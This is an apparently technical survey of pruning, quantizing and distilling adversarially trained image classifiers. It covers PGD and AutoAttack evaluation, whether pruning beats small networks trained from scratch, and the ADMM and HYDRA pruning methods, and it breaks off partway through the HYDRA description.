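# Pruning, quantizing and distilling adversarially trained networks

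## Adversarial training, robust accuracy and the three ways to shrink a network

Adversarial training trains neural networks to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their input. It works best on large networks, which need a lot of memory and computation to classify each image. Phones, vehicles and small sensors often have too little of both, so engineers shrink a network before installing it. Pruning removes some of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits. Distillation trains a compact network to imitate a large one.

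Engineers developed these methods for ordinary networks, where they only had to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs. An adversarially trained network also has to keep its resistance to attack, which shrinking may damage first. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) describes an early experiment in which robustness fell sooner than accuracy as pruning increased.

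Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers. The usual datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

A classifier computes one score, or logit, for each class and assigns the image to the class with the highest score. Suppose a network $f$ correctly assigns image $x$ to class $y$. An adversarial example is a second image $x'$ with

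$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d .$$

The perturbation budget is $\epsilon$. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. Image files store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as fractions of that range. The standard budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. On MNIST the usual budget is 0.3 of the whole range.

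Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximization finds the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. For each batch of images, the training program constructs perturbations against the current weights, then takes a gradient step on the weights using the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies this procedure for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the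 loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\!\left( x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to move each pixel to raise the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so every pixel moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ then moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255, starting from a random point. Seven such steps add up to more than the budget of 8/255, so the attack can reach the edge and still move along it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial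 Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the compute for a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times that of a regular one.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found many different local maxima with nearly the same loss. This gave them a reason to trust such a simple attack, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

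### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Authors often write the two as a pair, such as 87.3/45.8 for the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Robust accuracy depends on the attack. The same network scored 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one.

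Researchers therefore need a standard attack that is hard to misconfigure. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail on it.

Two of the four attacks are variants of PGD that set their own step size, starting at $2\epsilon$ and halving it when progress stalls. One maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a ratio of differences between logits. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks to almost nothing and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any classification, but it leaves the ratio unchanged. Gradient masking, also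 called gradient obfuscation, occurs when a network looks robust because its gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For 13 of them, it lowered the reported robust accuracy by more than ten points. The drop is usually much smaller on networks trained with standard adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues put the gap between AutoAttack and a good 40-step PGD attack at about one point.

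The best networks have improved a lot since 2017. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. Bunzel found that the leaderboard's networks were on average 7.6 percentage points worse on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points worse on ImageNet.

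A target of 100% isn't sensible at these budgets either. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network. Assuming they would classify all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be only about 90%, because some perturbed images no longer matched their labels. Three raters is a small sample, but the team's separate extrapolation from training runs also levelled off near 90%.

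### Why robustness seems to need a large network

Robust classification may take a more flexible network because it can require a more complicated boundary. An attacker can move each point anywhere in a square centered on it, with sides twice the budget. A straight line that separates two groups of points may cut through some of these squares, and a robust classifier has to bend its boundary around them.

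Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects adversarial training on MNIST. They started with a small convolutional network (two filters in the first layer, four in the second, then 64 hidden units) and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks classified images accurately after ordinary training, but assigned every image to one class when trained against PGD. As size increased, the loss on adversarial examples fell. On CIFAR-10, a network ten times wider also did better.

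In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that their smallest MNIST network scored 98.25% on clean images and 0% on adversarial ones after ordinary training, but 11.35% on both after adversarial training. The digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the MNIST test set, so this is the score of a network that always outputs "1". With a larger network on CIFAR images, they also found that adversarial training leaves fewer weights at or near zero than ordinary training does, so fewer weights can probably be removed without losing accuracy.

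Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a function with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy data points in $d$ dimensions to below the noise level, its steepest slope must be at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$. Fitting the points at all takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly, so that small input changes cause small output changes, takes roughly $nd$. The proof relies on assumptions about how the data are distributed, and Bubeck and Sellke called their application of it to image data "highly speculative". *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) loosens several of the theorem's assumptions, including the restriction to functions with a single output, which excludes ordinary multi-class classifiers.

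The capacity experiments were early and used small problems, but recent figures mostly agree with them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoAttack results on ImageNet at 4/255 for four sizes of ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks. Robust accuracy was 50.1% with 28.6 million parameters, 53.6% with 50.3 million, 58.5% with 88.8 million and 60.5% with 198.1 million. The test used 1,000 images, so each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The gap between the two largest networks could be chance, but the ten-point gap between the smallest and the largest could not.

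Size alone does not determine robust accuracy. On the same list, three networks of another design, Swin-B, each have 87.8 million parameters and differ only in their training, but their robust accuracies are 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7%.

Bartoldson and colleagues worked out part of what training can buy. They trained WideResNets, a common family of image classifiers, of eight sizes on CIFAR-10 with synthetic images of varying number and quality, and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

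$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants, two of which ($B$ and $E$) depend on image quality. A smaller network raises the first term, and more data can make up for that by lowering the second. Guided by the formula, they trained a network of 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% under AutoAttack. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters, used the same amount of training computation, and was about a point worse. The formula also implies that halving a network from its most efficient size costs only about 10% more training computation for the same loss.

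The order of training may matter as well. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started with a narrow network and widened it during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.70% to 56.94%, with 21% fewer parameters than a standard ResNet-18. The method also smooths the weights during training, which plain adversarial training does not, so growth may not explain the whole gain. Still, the capacity argument is best read as applying to a fixed training recipe, under which a larger network is usually more robust. It does not rule out a small network that reaches the same robustness by another route, and compression methods are attempts to find one.

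### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Pruning multiplies the weights by a mask of zeros and ones:

$$\hat\theta = m \odot \theta, \qquad m \in \{0,1\}^p, \qquad \|m\|_0 \le (1-s)\,p .$$

Here $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication and $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask. The sparsity $s$ is the share of weights removed, so $s = 0.9$ keeps one weight in ten. Unstructured pruning can remove any weight. Structured pruning removes whole filters or channels, leaving a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on standard hardware.

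The usual sequence is to train the full ("dense") network, prune it, then fine-tune the remaining weights. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, catalogued 26 methods for pruning with robustness in mind. Of these, 15 follow this order, nearly all with adversarial training both before and after pruning, and the rest prune before or during training. Some methods alternate pruning and fine-tuning over several rounds, but the comparisons that Piras and colleagues cite found a negligible difference between this and pruning once. Pavlitska and colleagues concluded from their review that skipping fine-tuning severely weakens robustness.

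Quantization rounds each weight to a fixed grid of levels:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left( \mathrm{round}(w/\Delta),\; -2^{b-1},\; 2^{b-1}-1 \right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the grid spacing, $b$ is the number of bits, and the clip function moves values beyond either end of the grid to the nearest end. Eight bits allow 256 levels and two bits allow four. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers instead of the usual 32-bit numbers cuts their memory to a quarter. The same rounding can apply to activations, the intermediate values that a network computes for each image.

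Pruning and quantization both use step functions, which are a problem for training because it needs derivatives. The derivative of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, since a tiny change in $w$ usually doesn't change the rounded value. Choosing which weights belong to the top 10% is also a step function. The straight-through estimator applies the step function when computing the network's output, but treats it as the identity, with derivative one, when computing gradients.

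With a grid spacing of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.2. If the loss has gradient −0.5 with respect to the rounded weight, the estimator uses the same gradient to update the unrounded weight, which the training program also stores. With a learning rate of 0.1, the unrounded weight moves to 0.284, and its rounded value becomes 0.3. Smaller updates would add up in the unrounded weight until it crossed 0.25 and rounded to 0.3.

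For pruning, many methods attach an importance score $s_i$ to each weight and keep the weights with the highest scores. The estimator then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \theta_i \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat\theta_i},$$

which is generally not zero even for a weight that the mask has switched off. A weight that the program removed early can therefore win its place back.

The straight-through estimator is a crude trick, which *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and calls "clearly a biased estimator". Its sign is correct with one layer of neurons, but this isn't guaranteed with more hidden layers. According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), some authors reserve the name for a more careful estimator, derived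 for neurons that switch on at random. Work on compression generally uses it for the plain version, which sets the derivative to one.

Distillation leaves the large network alone and uses it as a teacher. A small student network, of whatever design the engineer likes, learns to match the teacher's outputs by minimizing

$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left( \mathrm{softmax}(z_T(x)/\tau) \,\big\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(z_S(x)/\tau) \right),$$

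where $z_T$ and $z_S$ are the logits of teacher and student, softmax turns logits into probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. The temperature $\tau$ flattens the probabilities when it is above one, so that the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher finds plausible. In robust distillation the student usually has to match the teacher on perturbed images as well. *DARD* (2025), for instance, trains the student on a robust teacher's probabilities for both clean and adversarial images.

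Bubeck and Sellke's theorem limits how smoothly a network with a given number of parameters can fit noisy training data. They showed that distillation cannot, in principle, escape this limit. The bound depends on the student's parameter count, and a larger teacher improves it only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the teacher's size. The theorem does not determine how much robust test accuracy a student can gain over the same small network trained alone.

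## Pruning a large robust network or training a small one

Pruning starts from a large trained network, and training that network adversarially takes a lot of compute. If a small network trained from scratch (from random weights) were as robust as the pruned one, there would be no reason to train the large one. With ordinary training, small networks trained from scratch often did match pruned ones in accuracy.

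### Training from scratch on clean images

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, pruned networks with several structured methods and one unstructured method. For each pruned network, they trained another of the same shape normally, starting from new random weights. They tried two training lengths, because a small network needs less computation for each epoch, or pass through the training images. The first was the same number of epochs as the large network had. The second used roughly the same total computation as the large network, up to a limit of twice the epochs on ImageNet.

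With structured pruning, small networks trained from scratch nearly always matched the pruned and fine-tuned ones. A ResNet-34 with some filters removed reached 72.56% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. A network of the same shape trained from scratch reached 72.77% with the first training budget and 73.03% with the second. The team concluded that the weights kept from the large network had little value, and that pruning mainly helps by finding good layer sizes.

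Unstructured pruning was an exception. A ResNet-50 with 60% of its weights removed scored 76.09% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, compared with 74.91% for the same sparse network trained from scratch on the larger training budget. On CIFAR-10, training from scratch did about as well as fine-tuning at 80% sparsity but worse in two of three networks at 95%.

Even the structured result depends on how the comparison is set up. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, pointed out that Liu's team had fine-tuned some networks with a learning rate that was much too low. In their test, they removed 95% of the filters from half the layers of a ResNet-34, using 100 ImageNet classes. Training the small network from scratch for 120 epochs gave 76.67% accuracy. Training the dense network for 30 epochs, pruning it and fine-tuning for 90 gave 77.64% with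 an initial learning rate of 0.01, and 79.57% with 0.1. When they matched total computation instead of epochs, the dense phase shrank to two or three epochs and pruning lost its advantage (75.79%). When they removed 50% of the filters instead, pruning stayed about two points ahead whether they matched epochs or computation.

### Small networks that get stuck

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with adversarial training. They multiplied the size of every layer by a width factor $w$ and trained a network of each width from scratch. They also trained wider networks adversarially while using an optimization method called ADMM to remove whole filters, until the networks had shrunk to the same widths. Because they removed the same share of every layer, a network pruned to width 1 has the same shape as one that started at width 1, and only the weights differ.

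On MNIST, the width-1 and width-2 networks trained from scratch both predicted "1" for every image (11.35% accuracy). Pruning to width 1 gave 96.22/89.41 when starting from width 4 and 97.31/92.16 when starting from width 8. Starting from width 2 also gave 11.35%, presumably because the width-2 network had itself failed to train.

A width-1 network can therefore be robust on MNIST, but training from scratch fails to find the right weights. Ye and colleagues tried seven random initialization methods and three optimizers, running each combination with ten random seeds. All but two combinations averaged 11.35% accuracy. The other two still averaged well below the pruned network, which they took as further evidence for pruning.

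However, the averages hide large differences between individual runs. One exception averaged 19.68/19.02, and only one of its ten runs succeeded. If the other nine scored 11.35%, the successful run must have scored about 94.6/88.0, which is close to the pruned network. The other exception averaged 78.86/70.47, so at least eight of its ten runs must have scored above 11.35%. Small networks trained from scratch on MNIST therefore sometimes reach good robustness, but success depends heavily on the starting point.

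Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, worked out why this happens for linear classifiers. Suppose class $k$ has weight vector $w_k$. By choosing the perturbation, an attacker can raise the lead of a wrong class $j$ over the correct class $y$ to

$$(w_j - w_y)\cdot x + \epsilon \,\|w_j - w_y\|_1 .$$

Larger weights help the classifier tell the classes apart, but they also enlarge the second term, which always favours the attacker. With all the weights at zero, the loss is $\log K$ for $K$ classes (about 2.3 for ten), whatever the attacker does. The team proved that above a certain budget no other weights do better, so the best linear classifier gives the same output for every input.

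The proof doesn't carry over to deep networks, but the team saw similar behaviour in them. Under a larger budget, gradients were smaller early in training and the weights moved away from their starting values more slowly. Deep networks can also get stuck because of dead neurons, which output zero for every training image. Perturbations don't affect a dead neuron, so adversarial training tends to favour it. A narrow layer has fewer neurons, so it is more likely to lose all of them. No gradient can then pass back through that layer, and the network's output becomes constant.

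The remedy is to start with an easy attack. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues raised the budget during training according to

$$\epsilon(d) = \min\!\left(\epsilon_{\max}\,\frac{d}{D},\; \epsilon_{\text{target}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the current epoch and $D$ the number of epochs in the schedule. On CIFAR-10 they set $\epsilon_{\max}$ to 16/255 and the target to 8/255, so the attack reached full strength halfway through. They consider such a warm-up necessary for small networks, whose good solutions ordinary adversarial training often misses. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) describes a similar failure at large budgets, where the loss stayed high even on the training images. Starting from weights trained at a smaller budget brought it down.

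A network stuck at 11.35% is thus a poor baseline. It measures the training schedule more than the value of a large network.

### The gain on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments of Ye and colleagues are more informative, because even their narrowest ResNet trained successfully. Width 16 is a standard ResNet-18. A convolutional layer's weight count grows roughly with the square of the width, so the width-8 network has about a quarter of the full network's weights and the width-1 network about 0.4%. Each cell gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy against ten-step PGD at 8/255.

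| Width | Share of full network's weights | Trained from scratch | Pruned from twice the width | Pruned from width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 57.16/34.40 | 64.53/37.90 | 64.17/37.99 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 71.16/42.45 | 73.21/43.14 | 71.80/42.86 |
| 4 | 6% | 77.35/44.99 | 78.12/45.49 | 78.85/47.19 |
| 8 | 25% | 77.26/47.28 | 81.83/48.00 | 81.83/48.00 |

Pruning from twice the width raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points at width 1, but by only 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7 points at the other widths. The test set has 10,000 images, so each robust accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point. Clean accuracy rose more, by 7.4 points at width 1 and 4.6 at width 8. The width-8 gain is suspicious because the width-8 baseline has slightly lower clean accuracy than the width-4 baseline, despite having four times as many weights.

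Starting from a wider network usually made little difference. Networks pruned to width 1 scored between 37.78% and 38.01% whether they started at width 2, 4, 8 or 16. Starting from the full-size network made a larger difference only for networks pruned to width 4, where it added 1.7 points.

The pruning algorithm also mattered less than having a larger network to prune. Ye and colleagues tried simply pruning a trained ResNet and retraining it. Starting from a network twice as wide as the target, this gave 38.05% robust accuracy at width 1 and 43.09% at width 2, about the same as the ADMM method. Starting from width 16, it did worse, and it scored below networks trained from scratch at width 2 (42.14% against 42.45%) and width 8 (46.4% against 47.28%).

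Better training can produce gains of the same size without any pruning. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues trained the same width-8 ResNet with and without the linear warm-up. The warm-up raised robust accuracy from 45.00% to 46.54% against ten-step PGD, and from 42.74% to 44.31% against a 100-step attack that sets its own step size. At this width, the warm-up improved robust accuracy about twice as much as pruning from a full ResNet-18 did.

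### Sparse networks trained from scratch

Unstructured pruning has a much larger advantage over training from scratch. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to 82.7/51.9, then pruned it by learning which weights matter most under attack. They also trained sparse VGG16 networks from scratch. At 90% sparsity, the pruned network scored 80.5/49.5 and the network trained from scratch scored 74.7/45.6. At 95%, the scores were 78.9/48.7 and 71.5/42.3. At 99%, the pruned network still scored 73.2/41.7, while the network trained from scratch fell to 34.4/24.6.

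Part of this advantage comes from the HYDRA algorithm. The simplest pruning method, removing the smallest weights and fine-tuning, gave 47.7% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity and 34.1% at 99%. These results are still 2.1 and 9.5 points better than training from scratch, so starting from a trained network also helped.

Sparsity also hurt robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. In another experiment, Sehwag and colleagues trained a much smaller VGG from scratch with 75% of its weights missing. It reached 74% of the dense network's robust accuracy after adversarial training, but 92% of the dense network's clean accuracy after ordinary training.

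But a sparse VGG16 may be the wrong baseline. At 99% sparsity it has about 153,000 weights. The width-2 ResNet of Ye and colleagues has roughly 175,000, all in ordinary dense layers, and reached 71.16/42.45 from scratch. This almost matches HYDRA's pruned network and is nearly 18 points above HYDRA's scratch baseline in robust accuracy. The comparison is rough because Sehwag and colleagues used a stronger attack, with 50 steps and ten restarts, but also trained on 500,000 extra images. Still, the gap to the scratch baseline is large enough to suggest that much of the collapse at 99% came from training a very sparse VGG16, and that a narrow dense network would have done far better.

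### What a fair baseline needs

**Training time.** The small network should get the computation that the pruning route spends on the large one. If the large network needs $K_1$ epochs at a cost of $F_1$ operations per image, and the pruned network $K_2$ epochs of fine-tuning at a cost of $F_2$, Wang and colleagues give the matching number of scratch epochs as

$$K_1\,\frac{F_1}{F_2} + K_2 .$$

Halving the width of a convolutional network cuts its computation to about a quarter. Training the wider network for 100 epochs and fine-tuning the pruned, half-width network for another 100 therefore takes about as much computation as training a half-width network from scratch for 500 epochs. The attack steps of adversarial training multiply the computation in both cases and leave the ratio unchanged. Ye and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 300 epochs and doubled this when the loss was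 still falling. That is a long schedule, but training a full-size ResNet-18 for 300 epochs takes about as much computation as 1,200 epochs at width 8. HYDRA uses 100 epochs of training, 20 of pruning and 100 of fine-tuning, so a network trained from scratch on its standard 100-epoch schedule gets less than half as many passes over the data.

Adversarially trained networks often lose robust test accuracy late in training, a problem known as robust overfitting. A fair comparison therefore uses each network's best epoch, so the method for finding that epoch matters.

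Ye and colleagues reported each network at the epoch with the lowest average loss on clean and adversarial *test* images. This inflates every score slightly, especially for networks whose accuracy varies a lot between epochs. They used the same rule for the pruned networks and the baselines, so it doesn't necessarily favour either, but it could produce gains as small as 0.5 to 0.7 points. Choosing the epoch on held-out training images would remove the problem.

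Ten-step PGD is too weak an attack to measure differences of this size reliably. When Piras and colleagues pruned networks with published methods and ran AutoAttack on them, robust accuracy was 1.7 to 6.4 points below the PGD figures in the original papers. For Ye and colleagues' method, with filter pruning on a ResNet-18, the gap was 1.7 to 3.2 points. Some of the gap may come from retraining the networks. But if it varies by several points between pruned networks, it could also differ between a pruned network and one trained from scratch. Piras and colleagues compared pruned networks with each other and with their dense originals, so their benchmark doesn't show whether it does.

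Sehwag and colleagues ran AutoAttack on two of their VGG16 networks. The dense network scored 48.3%, and the network with 95% of its weights removed scored 44.8%. Both scores are three to four points lower than with 50-step PGD, so pruning probably did not inflate the PGD result.

Ye and colleagues and Sehwag and colleagues both removed an equal share of every layer, which makes the comparison clean but doesn't produce the best small network available. Piras and colleagues found that unequal shares, chosen by a formula that takes little compute, raised the AutoAttack accuracy of networks pruned by weight size by 2.4 to 6.9 points. A small network trained from scratch could also benefit from better layer sizes. In ordinary training, Liu, Sun and colleagues found that a VGG with layer sizes taken from a pruned network matched a uniformly narrowed VGG while using a fifth of the parameters. ResNets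 and DenseNets gained little, because pruning shrank their layers almost uniformly anyway.

Finding good layer sizes seems to require a large trained network, which would defeat the purpose of training a small one directly, but one large training run may supply layer sizes for several small networks. The same team applied the pattern of layer sizes from a pruned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, and the result was much better than uniform narrowing.

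**Training data and recipe.** Extra data can matter more than pruning. In a separate test by Sehwag and colleagues, the full-size VGG16 of Ye and colleagues scored 79.4/44.2 with plain adversarial training. Sehwag and colleagues' own VGG16 with a tenth of its weights, trained from scratch with the newer recipe and extra images, scored 74.7/45.6. So a weak recipe for the network trained from scratch would be enough by itself to make pruning look valuable.

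Synthetic images have since raised the standard again, but mostly for large networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for instance, describes adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 1, 20 and 50 million generated images. Its classifiers are two wide ResNets and a vision transformer, none of them small.

The formula that Bartoldson's team fitted to WideResNets implies that extra images should help a moderately small network a good deal but can't remove the part of the loss that comes from having too few parameters. That part could dominate in a network with 1% of the usual weights. This is an extrapolation to sizes far below those used for the fit, and testing it directly on networks with a few hundred thousand weights would take little compute.

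### When the large network repays its cost

If a robust large network already exists, pruning is the sensible default, because fine-tuning the pruned network takes far less compute than training a small one for the equivalent of the whole pipeline. Pruning is also the sensible default when someone needs networks of several sizes, since all of them can be pruned from one dense network.

If the large network would have to be trained just to be pruned, it makes sense to train the small one first, as a narrow dense network with a warm-up of the perturbation budget and whatever extra data is available. When the target has a quarter of the full network's weights, the evidence from ResNets suggests that pruning will add less than a point of robust accuracy, and the extra computation is probably better used on the small network. When the target has 1% or less, or the small network is stuck or has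 a high loss on its own training images, a larger network is worth trying. Twice the width is a reasonable start if the wider network trains successfully. Pruning is then justified if the pruned network beats the small one under AutoAttack, at equal total computation, by clearly more than the difference between two runs with different random seeds. Distilling a large network into the small one would use some of the same computation and should be held to the same test.

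## Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest way to choose a mask is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so setting a weight of 0.01 to zero changes the sum by only a hundredth of that input. The mask is

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\theta_i| \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the threshold $t$ is just high enough to give the required sparsity.

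### Why magnitude pruning does worse on robust networks

Magnitude pruning works well after ordinary training but less well after adversarial training. Sehwag and colleagues removed 99% of the weights of an ordinarily trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and after fine-tuning its accuracy had fallen by about a tenth, from 95.1% to 86.1%. The same procedure cut an adversarially trained VGG16's clean accuracy from 82.7% to 63.2% and its robust accuracy by about a third, from 51.9% to 34.1%.

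Part of the explanation is that, as Ye and colleagues found, adversarial training leaves fewer weights near zero, so pruning to a high sparsity removes weights that the network uses. When they removed the smallest filters from ResNets, almost all of the networks scored 10% on both clean and robust accuracy before retraining, which is chance level for ten classes. Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, but a network cut from full size to one sixteenth of the width reached only 60.26% clean and 36.18% robust accuracy, the latter about two points below what their own method achieved.

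Robust networks may also depend more on each weight. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, set random weights to zero in small MNIST networks to imitate faulty hardware. Adversarially trained networks lost accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary ones, with a clear gap once more than 20% of the weights were zeroed. The evidence is weak because standard deviations across five runs sometimes exceeded 30 points. In the same experiments, removing 80% of the weights by magnitude and retraining the rest reduced accuracy under PGD only slightly, from 91.2% for the dense network to 89.6%.

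A more general problem is that the size of a weight is only a rough guide to its effect on the loss. Suppose that the loss under attack has gradient $g_i$ and second derivative $H_{ii}$ with respect to weight $\theta_i$. Setting that weight to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_i \approx -g_i\,\theta_i + \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii}\,\theta_i^2 .$$

Magnitude pruning ranks the weights correctly if every $g_i$ is zero and every $H_{ii}$ is the same. Otherwise, a small weight can matter more than a large one if the loss is more sensitive to it. The formula treats each weight separately, although pruning removes many at once.

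### Shrinking weights during adversarial training

Ye and colleagues kept the magnitude rule but changed the weights before applying it. Their method continues adversarial training while pushing unwanted weights towards zero, so that removing them at the end does little damage. If $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ is the average loss under attack that adversarial training minimizes, the method solves

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to } \theta_l \in S_l \text{ for every layer } l,$$

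where $S_l$ is the set of all weight settings for layer $l$ with at most $\gamma_l$ nonzero weights. Gradient descent cannot respect this constraint directly, because a step from a sparse setting nearly always makes some of the zeros nonzero.

ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, gets around this by splitting the problem in two. Each layer gets an auxiliary copy of its weights, $z_l$, with the constraint $\theta_l = z_l$. The copy always satisfies the sparsity constraint, while the weights can take any value and follow the gradient. The multipliers $u_l$ are a running total of the differences between the two. Each round has three steps.

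1. **Train the weights.** The program attacks the current network with PGD (ten steps on CIFAR-10) and updates the weights to reduce
$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_l \|\theta_l - z_l + u_l\|_2^2 .$$
The second term pulls each weight towards $z_l - u_l$, with a strength $\rho$ that Ye and colleagues set to 0.001.
2. **Project.** The program replaces the copy with the point of $S_l$ nearest to $\theta_l + u_l$. To find that point, it keeps the $\gamma_l$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero.
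3. **Update the multipliers.** The program adds $\theta_l - z_l$ to $u_l$.

Suppose that a layer has two weights, 0.9 and −0.4, and may keep one. The first projection keeps 0.9 and sets the other weight's copy to zero, so that weight's multiplier becomes −0.4. Training now pulls the weight towards +0.4, which is a stronger pull than one towards zero. If the weight is useless, it shrinks quickly. If it is important for resisting attacks, the loss holds it at, say, −0.35. The next projection compares 0.9 with −0.35 − 0.4 = −0.75 in magnitude and still keeps 0.9. If the weight is at −0.3 a round later, the comparison is between 0.9 and −1.05, and the projection keeps the second weight instead. ADMM can therefore keep a weight that started out smaller, provided that adversarial training keeps it away from zero for long enough.

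Removing larger groups of weights changes only the projection. For filter pruning, the projection ranks whole filters by the sum of their squared weights. Ye and colleagues also tried column pruning, which removes the weights at the same position in every filter of a layer. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, removing single weights preserved clean and robust accuracy best, and removing filters preserved them worst.

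ADMM's splitting seems to matter at high sparsity. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Ye and colleagues replaced ADMM with proximal gradient descent, which shrinks weights without keeping multipliers. Training failed when they removed a large share of the weights, while ADMM gave good results in the same training time. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best mask, because the loss of a deep network has many local minima.

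### Learning an importance score for each weight

HYDRA, the method of Sehwag and colleagues, freezes the weights and trains the mask. It starts from an adversarially trained network and attaches to each weight an importance score, with the initial value

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{6}{n_l}} \cdot \frac{\theta_i}{\max_j |\theta_j|},$$

where the maximum is over all weights in the same layer and $n_l$ is the number of inputs to each of the layer's neurons or filters. In every layer, the program keeps the $k$ weights whose scores have the largest absolute values. Because the scores start in proportion to the weights, the first mask is exactly the one that magnitude pruning would choose.

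The program then improves this mask. For each batch of images, it attacks the pruned network with PGD, computes the loss on the perturbed images, and uses the straight-through estimator to update the scores of all the weights, including those that are switched off. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the masked weight and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the update is

$$|s_i| \leftarrow |s_i| - \eta\,\theta_i\,g_i .$$

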